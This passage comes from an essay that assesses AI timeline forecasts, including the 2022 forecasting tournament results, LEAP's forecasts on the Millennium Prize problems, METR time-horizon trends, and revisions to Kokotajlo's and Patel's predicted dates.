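The 2016 forecasts have since turned out badly wrong in mathematics too. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of important AI results on problems that had occupied leading mathematicians and computer scientists for decades. AI therefore reached the theorem milestone 40 years before the 2016 median date and 11 years before the 2022 one. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.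 Someone who thinks the milestone also requires AI to choose which theorems are worth proving may not count it as reached.

The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about folding laundry and far too pessimistic about mathematics. This matches the order Erdil derived from evolution, in which machines master scientific reasoning before they master handling objects.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

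In 2022, superforecasters and specialists made more careful predictions in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants tried to persuade one another and gave probabilities for possible outcomes. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

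| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

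If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four. If the results always occurred together, the chance would be about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about the pace of AI that affected all four forecasts.

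Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't simply slow to expect technological change. Their median forecasts for the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024 were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours the algorithms. They still give forecasters a reason to start from the trend on questions like these, and to depart from it only if they can explain why.

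### The Riemann hypothesis

The institute's expert panel, LEAP, later made forecasts about a much harder problem in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, soon after AI reached the gold-medal standard. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

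AI succeeded within about a year. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers.

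The forecasts haven't resolved yet. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. The Poincaré conjecture, the one problem people had solved earlier, was accepted seven years after publication. A similar delay would push acceptance past 2030, and the panel's median forecast of about 20% for 2030 would then look sensible, even though AI did the mathematics in 2026.

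If the institute accepts a solution by 2040, the squared errors will be 0.04 for a forecast of 81%, 0.16 for 60% and 0.49 for 30%. The most confident quarter of the panel would score far better than the most doubtful quarter. One event can't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but a quarter of the experts had thought AI would probably not solve the problem within 15 years, and it did so in about one year.

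The superforecaster in the interview, Dan Mayland, had given a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and a rival company solved one about 20 months later. The insider's date was better here than the outside experts' probabilities, but insiders' dates aren't reliable in general. Elon Musk's dates for robotaxis, for example, were badly wrong.

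In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody can predict. They distinguished progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Armstrong and Sotala took the hypothesis's age as a hint that a proof wasn't close. The proof came 14 years later. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule would have given about an 8% chance of a proof within that time.

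The hypothesis had an exact endpoint, but that didn't help anyone estimate how far away a proof was. For human-level AI, as Armstrong and Sotala pointed out, forecasters don't even know which insights are missing. But the proof also weakens their distinction between grind and insight. AI companies spent years improving general models, largely by methods Armstrong and Sotala would call grind, and one of those models then helped find a proof that had seemed to need a rare insight. Mathematicians could have inferred from trends in AI ability that a proof was becoming more likely, although nothing in those trends pointed to November 2026.

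### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of under about 15 hours and a 20% chance of over about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The doubling time since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up.

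In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That was below Cotra's forecast, with ten months of the year remaining. In early March she wrote that the forecast already felt much too low, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Both of her figures now look wrong. If the newest models have a time horizon of about 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At the current pace, the first error amounts to less than three months of progress and the second to about five months. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks and has trouble measuring horizons this long.

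Cotra's difficulty was choosing which past trend to extend. If a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 doubles every 7 months, it reaches 18 hours by the end of 2026. It reaches 41 hours with METR's January estimate of a 4.3-month doubling time for models since 2023, and 112 hours with its estimate of 2.9 months for models since 2024. Forecasts based on the same kind of data therefore differ more than sixfold after 13 months because of the choice of trend alone.

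### How Kokotajlo and Patel changed their dates

Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, in which AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Later that year he moved his own forecast to about 2030. During 2026 he brought it forward again, and in the November debate he expected superintelligence in 2027. These dates refer to somewhat different events, so the gaps between them overstate or understate how far his forecast moved, but the direction of each change is clear.

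Most of his changes followed new evidence about the pace of progress. But in April 2026 he also shortened the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because a new model had impressed him.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, had long been sceptical of short timelines. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that AI's inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term". Even in early 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

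Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November 2026 and now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works and make progress by patiently combining known ideas.

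Patel shortened the forecast mainly by choosing a nearer endpoint. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel still held that AI's inability to learn on the job reduces its productivity and that people are wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel's new argument is that AI can automate AI research without that ability, and that the automated researchers will then develop it.

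### Good updating or a lack of grounding

New evidence can justify changing a forecast often. Someone who learned that METR's doubling time had halved and kept the same date would be ignoring evidence. But a change is a fault when the forecaster could have predicted it. A good forecast already includes whatever the forecaster expects to learn, so if Patel expected to move the date earlier next year, Patel should move it now.

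By this standard, forecasters as a group seem to update too slowly. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts have moved earlier over the past five years across surveys, prediction markets and computing models. Slow updating would produce this pattern, but so could one long run of surprising news that affected everyone. The past shifts alone are not a good reason to assume that forecasts will keep moving earlier.

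There is also a limit to how much a good forecaster should move back and forth. Suppose someone gives an event a probability p and revises it until the outcome is known. If the revisions are unpredictable, their squares should add up, on average, to the uncertainty at the start:

average total of (each change)² = p × (1 − p)

For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the squared changes in probability should therefore add up to 0.25 on average over the life of the forecast. Falling from 50% to 20% and returning to 50% adds 0.18 to the total and leaves the forecaster no closer to certainty. One such swing is reasonable, but a forecaster who makes several is probably overreacting to news. Kokotajlo's published dates show a single swing, so they are only weak evidence that he overreacts.

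The sudden forecast changes of November 2026 are harder to defend. Mowshowitz describes many people re-evaluating their timelines in response to one METR report on one company. Tadepalli had largely endorsed the report's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that the report covers how far AI has automated AI research. It provides no evidence about whether automated researchers could build AI that beats experts at everything, so anyone who expected an obstacle at that later stage has no reason to stop expecting one.

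Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although DeepMind's figures for research automation are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If AI help were determining which company leads, catching up should have been difficult for DeepMind. He acknowledges that its unreleased models may still be behind.

Most of the well-founded revisions are based on new measurements of the pace. When forecasters change their view of the endpoint, as Kokotajlo did with the required horizon and Patel did with AI research, they rely on argument and impressions, and nobody can check the new value. A forecaster can therefore respond correctly to all the news and still have a date that depends on an unsupported guess about the remaining distance.

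### From nearby milestones to human-level AI

People have some skill at forecasting AI over short periods. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI, in which forecasters clearly beat Laplace's rule. Their advantage was 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or these particular AI questions may have been harder than the rest.

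Skill at forecasting next year's test scores doesn't necessarily carry over to forecasting human-level AI. A test-score forecaster knows the endpoint, needs the trend to continue for only a year and soon learns the result. Moravec predicted to within two years when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them as he had expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-range accuracy, measured on the 38 resolved questions, with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Every correlation was close to zero. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future roughly as much as everyone else did, so they had no shared view for others to adopt.

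The record also offers no simple way to correct expert dates. Adding twenty years to offset optimism would have improved the predictions of the 1960s but made the 2022 milestone forecasts much worse. Wider ranges would have helped in both periods. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty because past predictions had come too early. The 2022 researchers needed it because their forecasts were too late, and they had given less than a 10% chance to eight things that happened.

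One tournament question is more directly about human-level AI. In 2022, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1% and the domain experts 9%. A "yes" would count heavily against the superforecasters, but AGI could still arrive at almost any later date if the answer is "no".
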